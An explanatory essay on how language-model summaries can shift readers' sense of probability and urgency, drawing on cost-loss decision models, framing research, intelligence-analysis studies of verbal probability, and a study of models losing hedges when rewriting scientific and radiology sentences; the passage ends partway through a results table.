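# How summarization choices by language models shift perceived urgency and decision thresholds

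## How a summary reaches a decision: probability, cost and urgency

People often use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize incident reports, patient records, company filings, scientific papers and customer reviews, and then read the summary instead of the original. In many cases the summary is a brief, a text the reader will use to decide or act. A brief can change what the reader does even if every statement in it is true, because the model has chosen which facts to keep, which to put first and how certain the text sounds.

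A change in a summary's wording may change what the reader believes, which may change what the reader decides. Either step can fail, and most studies measure only one or two of wording, belief and decision, so a clear account of how wording could affect a decision is useful. Decision theorists, weather forecasters and physicians worked out most of that account long before language models existed.

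### An alarm at a water intake

Suppose a night engineer at a water company writes the following report. The case and its numbers are invented.

> At 23:10 the solvent sensor at the river intake showed four times its usual level. Of its ten similar readings in the past five years, three came from real spills and seven from a fouled probe. A second sensor downstream shows a normal level, but it responds too slowly in cold water to rule out a spill. The laboratory is testing a hand sample and will have a firm result at 06:00. If there is a spill and the intake stays open until then, solvent will get into the settling tanks, and cleaning them will cost about £30,000. No household would receive affected water before noon. Closing the intake costs about £20,000, mostly for tankered water. If there is a spill and we never close the intake, we expect about £200,000 in damage.

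The duty manager, woken by a phone, asks a language model for three sentences. It might return this alarming brief:

> The solvent sensor at the river intake is showing four times its usual level. If there is a spill, solvent will get into the settling tanks before the laboratory reports at 06:00. Closing the intake now would prevent this.

Or it might return this reassuring one:

> Most readings like tonight's have come from fouled probes, and a second sensor shows a normal level. The laboratory will have a firm result at 06:00, and no household would receive affected water before noon. Closing the intake would cost about £20,000.

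Every sentence in both briefs is true to the source (the text a summary condenses), here the engineer's report. A manager will probably close the intake after reading the alarming brief, but go back to bed after reading the reassuring one.

Four choices separate the two texts. Compression, cutting a source to a small share of its length, forces the model to drop most of the facts. The alarming brief omits the record of three spills in ten readings, and both texts omit the £30,000 for cleaning the tanks. Order is what comes first, here either the high reading or the fouled probe. Psychologists call it an order effect when the sequence in which people meet information changes their judgment.

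Hedges are words and phrases that weaken a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". The alarming brief keeps one, the "if" before "there is a spill". The reassuring brief leaves out the engineer's warning about cold water, which makes the downstream sensor look like better evidence than it is. Confident phrasing is how sure the text sounds overall, beyond the effect of any single hedge. Both briefs are fairly restrained in this respect. A model could easily have written "the sensor has detected a solvent surge", which treats a fouled probe as ruled out.

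### When acting beats not acting

To see which of these differences ought to matter to the manager, leave the laboratory aside for a moment and suppose that she has to decide once and for all. Let p be the probability of a spill, C the cost of closing the intake, and L the loss if there is a spill and the intake stays open. Closing costs C whatever happens. Staying open costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at p × L. Closing is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, that is, when

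p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. At the water company it is 20/200, or 0.1. The chance of a spill is 0.3, so if tonight were the only opportunity, the manager should close.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces it to Ångström in 1922 and collects the ratios that researchers have estimated for real users. Most are low: 0.03 for raisin growers drying their crop, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If the chance of frost is 10 percent, an orchardist with a ratio of 0.05 should therefore protect the trees, while a road crew with a ratio of 0.125 should not grit. A brief that tells both of them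 "frost is unlikely" replaces the number they needed with a verbal probability, a word that stands for a chance.

For the same reason, a flat yes or no suits only some readers. Richardson examined yes/no rain forecasts five days ahead and found they had no value for users whose cost-loss ratio (C/L) was below about 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004) add that forecasters who issue unequivocal warnings make hidden assumptions about their users' cost-loss ratios and about how many false alarms those users will tolerate before they stop listening. They show that where false alarms do put people off, a forecaster can do better by warning only at a probability somewhat above C/L. A brief reduced to "close the intake" rests on the same assumptions, and the model may have no information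 about the manager's costs or her tolerance for false alarms.

### Acting now or waiting

The manager can close the intake now or wait until 06:00, when she will know from the laboratory whether the spill is real. To choose, she needs one more quantity, D, the extra loss that waiting causes if there is a spill. Here D is the £30,000 for cleaning the tanks.

If she closes now she pays C. If she waits and there is no spill, she pays nothing. If she waits and there is a spill, she closes at 06:00, pays C then, and pays D on top. Waiting therefore costs p × (C + D) on average, and closing now is cheaper when

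p > C/(C + D)

With C at 20 and D at 30 (in thousands of pounds), the threshold is 20/50, or 0.4. The chance of a spill is 0.3, so she should wait. Closing now would cost 20, while waiting costs 0.3 × 50, or 15, on average. The reassuring brief led to the better decision, though partly by making the downstream sensor look more reliable than it is.

D measures urgency as the amount lost by waiting. If D is zero, the threshold is 1 and only certainty justifies closing early. The threshold falls as D grows, until at D = 180 a late closure costs as much as never closing and the threshold is back at C/L, or 0.1. L does not appear in the formula for urgency. As long as the laboratory reports in time to prevent the £200,000 in damage, the size of that figure is no reason for the manager to act tonight, and a brief that dwells on it would push her toward closing for a reason unrelated to timing.

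*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) treats a more general case, using the example of an organizer of a Saturday event who can cancel on Thursday or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay more to cancel then. The organizer has to estimate how likely Friday's forecast is to make cancelling worthwhile, and how likely bad weather would still be if it does not. When the later forecast is perfect, the rule reduces to the early cost divided by the late cost, which is again 20/50 for the water company. Waiting for the laboratory result would be worth less if that result could be wrong.

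*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives physicians two probability thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold the physician should withhold treatment, above the "test-treatment" threshold the physician should treat without further tests, and between them the physician should test and let the result decide. The intake also has two thresholds if the hand sample costs money, say £3,000. The average costs, in thousands of pounds, are then 200p for ignoring the alarm, 3 + 50p for testing and waiting, and 20 for closing at once. Ignoring the alarm is cheapest below a probability of 0.02, and closing at once is cheapest above 0.34. A brief that is too alarming could therefore make the manager pay for a needless closure, and one that is too reassuring could mean that nobody sends the sample to the laboratory.

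Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the medical threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Substituting C for H and either L − C or D for B gives the same rule as C/L or C/(C + D), respectively. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against treating the formula as a description of how people decide. Physicians have made little use of the model because its thresholds look implausibly far from those seen in practice, and they attribute part of the gap to people weighing harms and benefits differently. Richardson's version likewise assumes a user who cares only about the long-run average, but a manager with one intake and one career may not. The formula can therefore help classify the ways a brief can influence a reader, but finding a given reader's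 actual threshold requires measurement.

### Several routes to the same decision

Each row changes one thing that a brief might lead the manager to believe. Amounts are in thousands of pounds.

| What the brief leads her to think | p | Threshold | Cost of closing now | Average cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer wrote | 0.3 | 0.4 | 20 | 15 | Wait |
| A spill is more probable | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 25 | Close |
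| Delay costs 80, not 30 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | 30 | Close |
| Closing costs 10, not 20 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 10 | 12 | Close |
| No laboratory result is coming | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 60 | Close |

She closes the intake in four of the five rows, and someone who saw only the closed valve could not tell which row applied. She closes it when a brief raises her estimate of p to 0.5, above her unchanged threshold of 0.4. She also closes it when a brief leaves p at 0.3 but makes D look like 80, because that lowers her threshold below 0.3. A changed decision therefore doesn't prove that a summary moved anyone's threshold.

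In the table, a change in p is a change in belief. A change in C or L is a change in perceived stakes, either the cost of acting or what the threat would cost if nobody acted. A change in D is a change in timing, because the company loses that money only by delaying. The last row also concerns timing, and a summary can cause this change without exaggerating anything. If a model omits the sentence about the laboratory, the manager believes that waiting will teach her nothing, so she returns to the once-and-for-all threshold of 0.1.

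*Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, OASIS's standard format for emergency alerts, has separate required fields for urgency, severity and certainty. In the urgency field, "Immediate" means that people should respond at once and "Expected" that they should respond within the next hour. In the certainty field, "Likely" means a probability above roughly 50 percent and "Possible" one at or below it. The protocol also has an optional headline and suggests a target of about 160 characters. Some displays may show only that headline. The three fields can record that an event is severe, improbable and not urgent, which a headline beginning "URGENT" cannot do.

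Economists face the same inference problem when they study choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that observed choices may fit many different combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers should therefore ask people for their probabilities directly. An experiment on summaries that followed Manski would ask each reader how probable the threat is and how much delay would cost before asking what they would do. It would also detect changes in belief that don't change the decision. For example, one brief might distort the manager's belief by raising her p from 0.3 to 0.39, yet she still waits. If the next brief raises it to 0.41 and she acts, that brief would seem responsible for the whole distortion to a researcher who recorded only her decisions.

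### Framing

So far the manager has calculated correctly from faulty inputs. But people can choose differently even when the inputs are the same. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) is the classic demonstration. Students were asked to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 22 percent took the certain option.

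Saving 200 out of 600 people and losing 400 of them are the same outcome. Framing here means presenting the same facts in a way that favors one judgment. In *To save or lose?*, Im and Chen (2022) gave a variant of this problem to 102,830 people and found a framing effect in all 49 countries they examined.

The cause of the framing effect is less settled. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and take risks to avoid losses that they would not take to win gains. David Mandel, whose objection the blog Data Colada has examined, argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the two groups believed different things and chose sensibly. For summaries, the answer determines whether framing changes what readers believe or only their attitude toward the same belief.

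Framing also depends on what a sentence leaves out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024), DeKay and Dou tested 81 variants of the framing effect and found that it could grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions gave the good part of the outcome, the bad part or both. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026), DeKay repeated the work with 1,697 people and found that some framing effect remained among the 477 who chose between fully described options. Omission therefore accounts for part of the framing effect. Because summaries have to omit things, a model with room for only one part of an outcome will frame the decision even if no one asked it to.

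A less famous experiment by Tversky and Kahneman is even closer to the alarming brief. In a two-stage game, players had a 75 percent chance of going out in the first stage with nothing. Those who got through would receive either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, and they had to choose before the game began. Seventy-four percent chose the "sure" $30. Another group saw the same prospects with the stages multiplied out, as a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, and only 42 percent chose the $30. People had evaluated the two-stage game as if they had already reached the second stage. "If there is a spill, solvent will get into the settling tanks" has the same structure. It includes the "if" but leaves out the 0.3 probability of a spill, so a reader may well weigh the ruined tanks as though the spill had happened.

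Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, takes such results as a sign that human judgment is adaptive rather than simply irrational. That seems a fair view of the duty manager, who has good reason to assume that whoever wrote the brief put the important things in it.

### Calibration

The arithmetic above takes p at face value, which is safe only if whoever supplied it is well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a certain probability happen about that often. For example, if they give a 30 percent chance of a spill on each of a hundred nights, spills should occur on about thirty of them.

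The water company could work out how much poor calibration costs it. Suppose its briefs put the chance of a spill at 50 percent on nights when the true rate is 30 percent. A manager who trusts them closes the intake every time, at £20,000 a night, when waiting would have cost £15,000 on average. Over ten alarms she wastes £50,000, even though she follows the correct rule. Richardson points out that forecasters can generally correct this kind of bias by relabelling. Once they know that their "50 percent" comes true three times in ten, they can print 30 instead. That takes a record of past statements and what happened afterwards. The engineer has a record of ten readings for the sensor, but nobody at the company has one for the summaries.

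## Words or numbers: experiments with national security officials

The water company's engineer told the manager that three of ten similar readings came from real spills. Writers of briefs more often use a word such as "possible" or "likely" and leave the reader to estimate the probability. Intelligence agencies have worried about this practice since the early Cold War, and about 2,000 national security officials have since taken part in experiments and surveys on it.

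In 1951 analysts at the CIA wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of the agency's Office of National Estimates, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

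A more damaging case followed in 1961, when President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells it from Peter Wyden's 1979 history. The chiefs put the chance of success at about 30 percent among themselves, but their written report told the president that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

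The officers left out the 30 percent estimate when they condensed their view into a sentence for the president. Gray came to believe that the phrase had enabled a blunder, and in 1977 he was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. His account is better evidence that the phrase changed Kennedy's belief about the odds than that it changed his decision. Nobody knows the lowest chance of success Kennedy would have accepted, and if it was 25 percent, he would have gone ahead even if he had been told 30 percent.

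### What the words are supposed to mean

Kent's remedy was a short list of phrases, each with a number. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" meant 50 and "probably not" meant 30, each give or take 10. "Almost certainly not" meant 7, give or take 5. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, point out that the scale has gaps (no phrase covers 15 percent, for instance) and that Kent did not base it on research into how analysts or their readers understand the phrases.

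The current American standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in its present form as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who state a likelihood must choose from a fixed list of terms covering seven probability bands. ODNI approved the directive again in June 2023, according to its page *IC Analytic Standards*, and still listed it on *Intelligence Community Directives* in April 2026. The amendments since 2015 concern yearly training and the ombudsman who hears complaints about bias, and they leave the probability bands unchanged.

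Ho and colleagues tested whether analysts read the words this way. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each probability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten, fitted each of eight phrases, and compared the answers with those of 27 British analysts. The table gives the average best-fitting probability for each phrase beside the official ranges, in percent.

| Phrase | Kent | Directive 203 | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
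|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 2–12 ("almost certainly not") | 1–5 | 23 | 17 |
| Very unlikely | none | 5–20 | 19 | 18 |
| Unlikely | 20–40 ("probably not") | 20–45 | 31 | 28 |
| Even chance | 40–60 | 45–55 | 48 | 50 |
| Likely | 63–87 ("probable") | 55–80 | 69 | 74 |
| Very likely | none | 80–95 | 83 | 83 |
| Almost certainly | 87–99 | 95–99 | 84 | 89 |

Both groups read the middle of the scale much as ODNI intends, but not the ends. An American analyst who writes "almost certainly" means at least 95 percent, but on average the Canadians took it to mean 84 percent, hardly more than "very likely", and put "remote" slightly above "very unlikely". The standard deviation for "remote" was about 31 points in both groups, so colleagues in the same service could read the word very differently.

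Ho and colleagues then built a new word list from the Canadian ratings, giving each phrase the range of probabilities that it fitted better than any other phrase did. Of the British analysts' readings, 79 percent fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53 percent for the American list and 56 percent for the list that Britain's Defence Intelligence uses. Some of the gain comes from wider ranges at the extremes, which catch more readings but convey less.

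Defining the words for readers does not solve the problem either. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, defines "very likely" as above 90 percent. Members of the public in Britain and Australia could consult the IPCC's definitions while they read sentences from one of its reports and estimated the probabilities. Only 27 percent of the British estimates and 25 percent of the Australian ones fell within the IPCC's ranges. A summary that quotes one sentence from such a report omits even the definitions.

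### "Likely" against 65 percent

The agencies have a serious argument for their reluctance to print numbers. A figure such as 65 percent can make a hunch look like a measurement, and a leader who mistakes one for the other may act on thin evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) turned this argument into testable predictions in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. If the argument is right, readers who get numbers should back risky proposals more readily, or at least react more strongly in whichever direction the numbers point, and they should see less need to gather further information.

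The participants included 208 students at the National War College and 199 at Air University, two American institutions that train mid-career officials. Of these students, 62 percent were US officers at about the rank of colonel, 25 percent civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies, and 13 percent foreign officers. Another 1,458 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

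The War College and online participants read invented cases about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Each case came in an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. In the hostage case, for example, the chance that analysts had located the hostages correctly was 80, 65 or 50 percent. The Air University group read only the neutral hostage case. Participants were randomly assigned to see every probability either as a percentage or as one of seven phrases. They then rated their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

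All three predictions failed. Online participants' support for action averaged 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words. At Air University, support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The War College group also favored gathering information more when it had numbers, though the difference was smaller.

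Across all the cases, support for action at the War College fell by only 0.10 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The one clear drop, of 0.92 points, came in the neutral hostage case. The finding that numbers make officials less willing to back risky action therefore comes from a single scenario, though that scenario gave much the same result in two separate groups.

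### Did both versions describe the same raid?

The meaning of the drop depends on whether the words and numbers stood for the same chances. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into seven equal parts, one for each phrase, and matched each phrase to the middle of its part, rounded to the nearest 5 percent. "Likely" became 65 percent and "unlikely" became 35. Participants in the word group saw the phrases in order, from "remote" to "almost certainly", but no percentages.

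People do not usually read the phrases as those midpoints. The next table shows the five estimates in the neutral hostage case, the usual readings from a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz, and, again, the readings of Ho and colleagues' analysts. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser cite the 1990 review for another purpose. All figures are in percent.

| Estimate | Word version | Number version | Mosteller and Youtz | Ho and colleagues' analysts |
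|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 65 | 69 | 69–74 |
| If so, special forces can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80 | 85 | 83 |
| ISIS will wound or kill US soldiers | Even chance | 50 | 50 | 48–50 |
| The raid will wound or kill civilians | Unlikely | 35 | 16 | 28–31 |
| ISIS will kill the hostages if the raid fails | Almost certainly | 95 | 86 | 84–89 |

Every row makes the raid look worse in numbers than in words, except the even chance, where there is little or no difference. Multiplying the first two rows puts the chance of getting the hostages out alive at 52 percent in the number version and about 59 percent on Mosteller and Youtz's readings of the words. The chance of hurting civilians is 35 percent in the number version and 16 percent on their readings. An official with a fixed threshold could sensibly support the raid after reading the words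 but oppose it after reading the numbers.

The drop in support may therefore be an ordinary response to worse odds, and the experiment cannot show that officials treat a given probability more cautiously when they see it as a number. Asking the word group what percentages they had in mind, as Manski would recommend, could have separated the two explanations. The mismatch may not explain the whole drop. The pessimistic hostage case gave an "even chance", or 50 percent, that the hostages were in the compound. People interpret those two phrasings the same way, yet online participants' support was still 0.78 points lower with numbers. But the words and numbers for other estimates in that version may not have matched. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave open whether the extra caution came from more careful thought about risk or from a bias against acting on numbers.

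The size of the effect matters more to someone reading a summary than its cause. If a source gives 35 percent and the brief says "unlikely", the reader may take that to mean 16 or 30 percent, whether an officer or a language model made the change. In the neutral hostage case, replacing five percentages with phrases raised officials' support for a raid by almost one point out of seven.

### When officials supply the probability

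A summary also carries over any errors in the original estimate. In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked the War College group and 1,561 online participants to estimate the chances that statements were true. Most of the statements were matters of fact, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and a few were forecasts. Some participants answered in percentages and others with the seven phrases.

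The researchers scored accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A false statement judged 90 percent likely scores 0.81, while one judged 60 percent likely scores 0.36.

Officials who used numbers scored 14 percent worse than officials who used words, and online participants who used numbers scored 11 percent worse. Those who used numbers did worse because they expressed too much certainty. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points from 50, compared with 19 for the phrases. Scoring the phrases requires converting them to numbers, and the penalty for using numbers depends on the conversion. With Mosteller and Youtz's values, it shrinks to 6 percent for the officials. The penalty also came mainly from the weakest estimators, and there was no significant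 difference among participants with better than median scores. The researchers rounded the percentages to the same seven steps as the phrases, so the comparison did not reward numbers for their greater precision.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 percent" to every question. They could generally tell more probable statements from less probable ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

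Officials were also overconfident when they used words, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Friedman concludes that the choice between words and numbers made no meaningful difference to the biases he found, which doesn't fit well with the 2017 result. The later sample is much larger, so it seems safer to conclude that officials are overconfident in either format and that numbers may make some of them a little worse.

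Friedman also found a bias toward false positives, meaning a tendency to believe false statements. He asked half of a group a question such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half the same question with the names reversed. The two average probabilities should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110 percent, and it was above 100 percent for 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false.

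Friedman connects this to the American estimate of Iraq's nuclear program in 2002. Analysts asked whether Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges, when the tubes were actually for conventional rockets. He advises assessing several explanations side by side, but briefs tend to have room for only one. The alarming brief about the water intake mentions a spill and not a fouled probe, so on his evidence a manager might overestimate the probability of a spill even though nothing in the brief is false or exaggerated. However, he tested single statements, not summaries.

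A short briefing reduced officials' overconfidence. Before the survey, Friedman gave a random group about a page of information explaining, with a chart, that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Their Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who did not see it, and nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers. They still did worse than someone who answered "50 percent" throughout. Friedman measured the effect in the same sitting, so nobody knows how long it lasts.

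### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts use the term "analytic confidence" for how well founded a judgment is, as distinct from how probable the event is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who knows nothing about an election may both say "50 percent", but only the first has good grounds for it. ODNI's directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not mistake one for the other.

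Compression encourages the opposite, because merging two sentences into one saves space. Suppose the water company's engineer had written: "A spill is unlikely, at about 30 percent. We have high confidence in that figure, because it rests on hundreds of similar readings." A summarizer might turn this into "We have high confidence that this is not a spill." The manager would put the probability of a spill at 0.3 after reading the engineer's version, but could easily put it at 0.05 after reading the summary. If no laboratory result were coming, her threshold for closing the intake would be 0.1, so she would close it after reading the engineer's version and leave it open after reading the summary.

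Official documents can blur probability and confidence. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, observe that this could have meant a 90 percent chance, or a 60 percent chance that most analysts agreed on. Friedman, Baker and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report's key judgments used none of the probability terms listed in its own guidelines.

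Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that even "confidence" on its own is too coarse, because it covers three things that can vary separately:

- Reliability of the available evidence is the extent to which a judgment rests on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst already believed.
- The range of reasonable opinion is how far informed people could differ about the probability.
- Responsiveness to new information is how much further study would be likely to change the estimate in the time available.

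Their two main cases come from the presidencies of George W. Bush and Barack Obama. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told Bush that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a nuclear weapons program, but that he could say so only with low confidence because the agency could not find the program's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. In 2011 the head of the CIA's bin Laden team thought there was a 95 percent chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, while the agency's deputy director put the chance at 60 percent. Obama ordered a raid on the compound.

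According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, analysts had been more certain about al-Kibar than about Abbottabad, with better evidence and more agreement among themselves. The cases differed in the value of waiting. The Syrian reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, and the agencies could still learn more about it. At Abbottabad they had run out of ways to learn more, and bin Laden might leave at any time. A one-line summary giving only likelihood and overall confidence would have made the Syrian case look at least as ready for action. It would have left out the risk of waiting and the prospect of learning more, which the laboratory result represented in the water intake example.

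Friedman and Zeckhauser then tested whether officials use these distinctions. They gave 223 officials at the National War College three invented cases about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. They varied the probability by 15 percentage points and described each of the three parts of confidence either favorably or unfavorably. The officials rated whether to approve a proposal, whether to gather more information, whether acting was ethically problematic and whether it would be hard to defend in public. Probability and each part of confidence influenced at least two of these ratings.

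The pattern is clearest in support for gathering more information. When analysts reported that further study could change their view, support averaged 5.32 out of 7 if they disagreed among themselves and 5.19 if they mostly agreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When analysts reported that further study would not change much, support was 5.01 if they disagreed and 4.31 if they mostly agreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible two-step rule, in which officials first ask whether they would learn anything by waiting and then whether the experts agree. The second step is harder to defend, since waiting takes time even when officials learn nothing from it. But because officials take it, a summary can make them wait by mentioning a dissent, or act by leaving it out, without changing the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser caution that a survey can show that officials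 respond to such information but not how much it would affect a real decision.

Confidence labels are also hard to combine. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, give the example of an organization that receives two warnings of the same cyberattack, both with "middle" confidence. The pair should reduce concern if both senders started out alarmed and then calmed down, but it is more serious than either warning alone if both started out sceptical and then began to worry. Kantor and colleagues found no clear rule for the general case. A model that condenses a week of such warnings into "multiple reports, medium confidence" omits whether the senders were becoming more or less worried, which the reader needs to know to interpret the warnings together.

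### The case for words and the case for numbers

There are reasons besides habit to use words. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", and the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 not to use percentages for likelihood at all. Ho and colleagues note that most people prefer to express uncertainty in words and find them more natural. The 2017 experiment also suggests that a coarse list stops hurried estimators from drifting to 95 percent. Numbers can also be ambiguous. Ho and colleagues point out that a reader may take a figure to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly" that much, which is close to Mandel's objection to the disease problem.

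Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. A reader whose threshold for acting is 0.65 would act on the second but not the first. Friedman, Baker and colleagues have the best evidence on whether analysts can make such fine distinctions. They took 888,328 forecasts about world politics, which 1,832 people had made as percentages in a tournament between 2011 and 2015, and rounded them to match the phrases that intelligence analysts use. Accuracy consistently fell, and the result did not depend on extreme forecasts or short time horizons.

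This is consistent with the finding that officials did worse with numbers. The tournament's forecasters each made at least 25 predictions in a year, and some had training or worked in teams, while the officials were answering a quick survey. Precise estimates are worth keeping when the estimator has shown skill, but they can mislead when they are first guesses.

Ho and colleagues recommend using both words and numbers, as in "very likely (90 to 95 percent)", with the range as wide as the evidence requires. This implies that a summarizer should keep any number in the source, since a reader cannot recover 35 percent from "unlikely". It does not justify adding numbers to a source that has only words, because changing "likely" to "65 percent" introduces a new estimate.

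## Lost hedges: scientific findings and radiology reports rewritten by models

Scientific papers and medical reports mostly express uncertainty with hedges such as "may" or "possibly" rather than percentages. A model can easily lose these words in a summary, because the sentence without them is still grammatical, on topic and a little shorter.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a chest X-ray report in which the radiologist saw more empty space than usual behind the breastbone. The radiologist named chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, as one possible explanation among others. Qwen3 8B, a small language model, paraphrased the sentence to say that COPD was the cause. The original wording gives a physician reason to order a breathing test, but a physician who reads only the paraphrase might start treatment at once,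 because COPD now seems probable enough to pass Pauker and Kassirer's test-treatment threshold.

Belem and colleagues use the term "certainty distortion" for cases where a rewritten text expresses more or less certainty than its source. They set out to measure how often this happens and in which direction.

### Comparing two texts for certainty

They first tried older classifiers, programs trained on human ratings that score one text at a time. These missed small changes. One classifier gave a finding that "suggested" the importance of liver disease a 0.997 probability of being certain, and gave a version with "strongly support" 0.999. Belem and colleagues therefore compared each source directly with its rewrite:

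1. A model rewrites the source.
2. A second model, GPT-5.4 mini, receives the two texts as "Text A" and "Text B", with no sign of which is the original. It reasons through the marks of certainty in each and then states which presents its main finding more confidently. The options are clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B and clearly B.
3. GPT-5.4 mini repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order, because models often favor a text for its position.
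4. If the two answers favor the same text but differ in strength, the weaker one counts. If they favor opposite texts, the pair counts as a tie.

The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites that sound more or less certain than their sources. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain, 15 sound less certain and 55 tie, the rate is 45 percent, and the model raises certainty twice as often as it lowers it.

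To check the judge, Belem and colleagues asked 129 American adults with university degrees to make the same comparison, each rating 20 pairs from a set of 240. Their agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-5.4 mini's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical participant's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore a better guide to the group's view than a single person. But because participants agreed so little, a "shift" means that readers on average lean toward hearing more or less certainty, and any particular reader may hear no difference.

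The judge also sometimes reports a shift in certainty where there is none. Belem and colleagues tested an early version on 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, and it reported a shift in 13 of them. On pairs with a deliberate change, it detected 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. The final version uses a finer scale and may have a different error rate, but some of the shifts in the results are probably noise.

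### What five models did to single sentences

Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which were chosen for their uncertain wording. The models also rewrote each scientific finding as a *New York Times* journalist would and simplified each radiology sentence for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty shifted and the ratio of increases to decreases in certainty.

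| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
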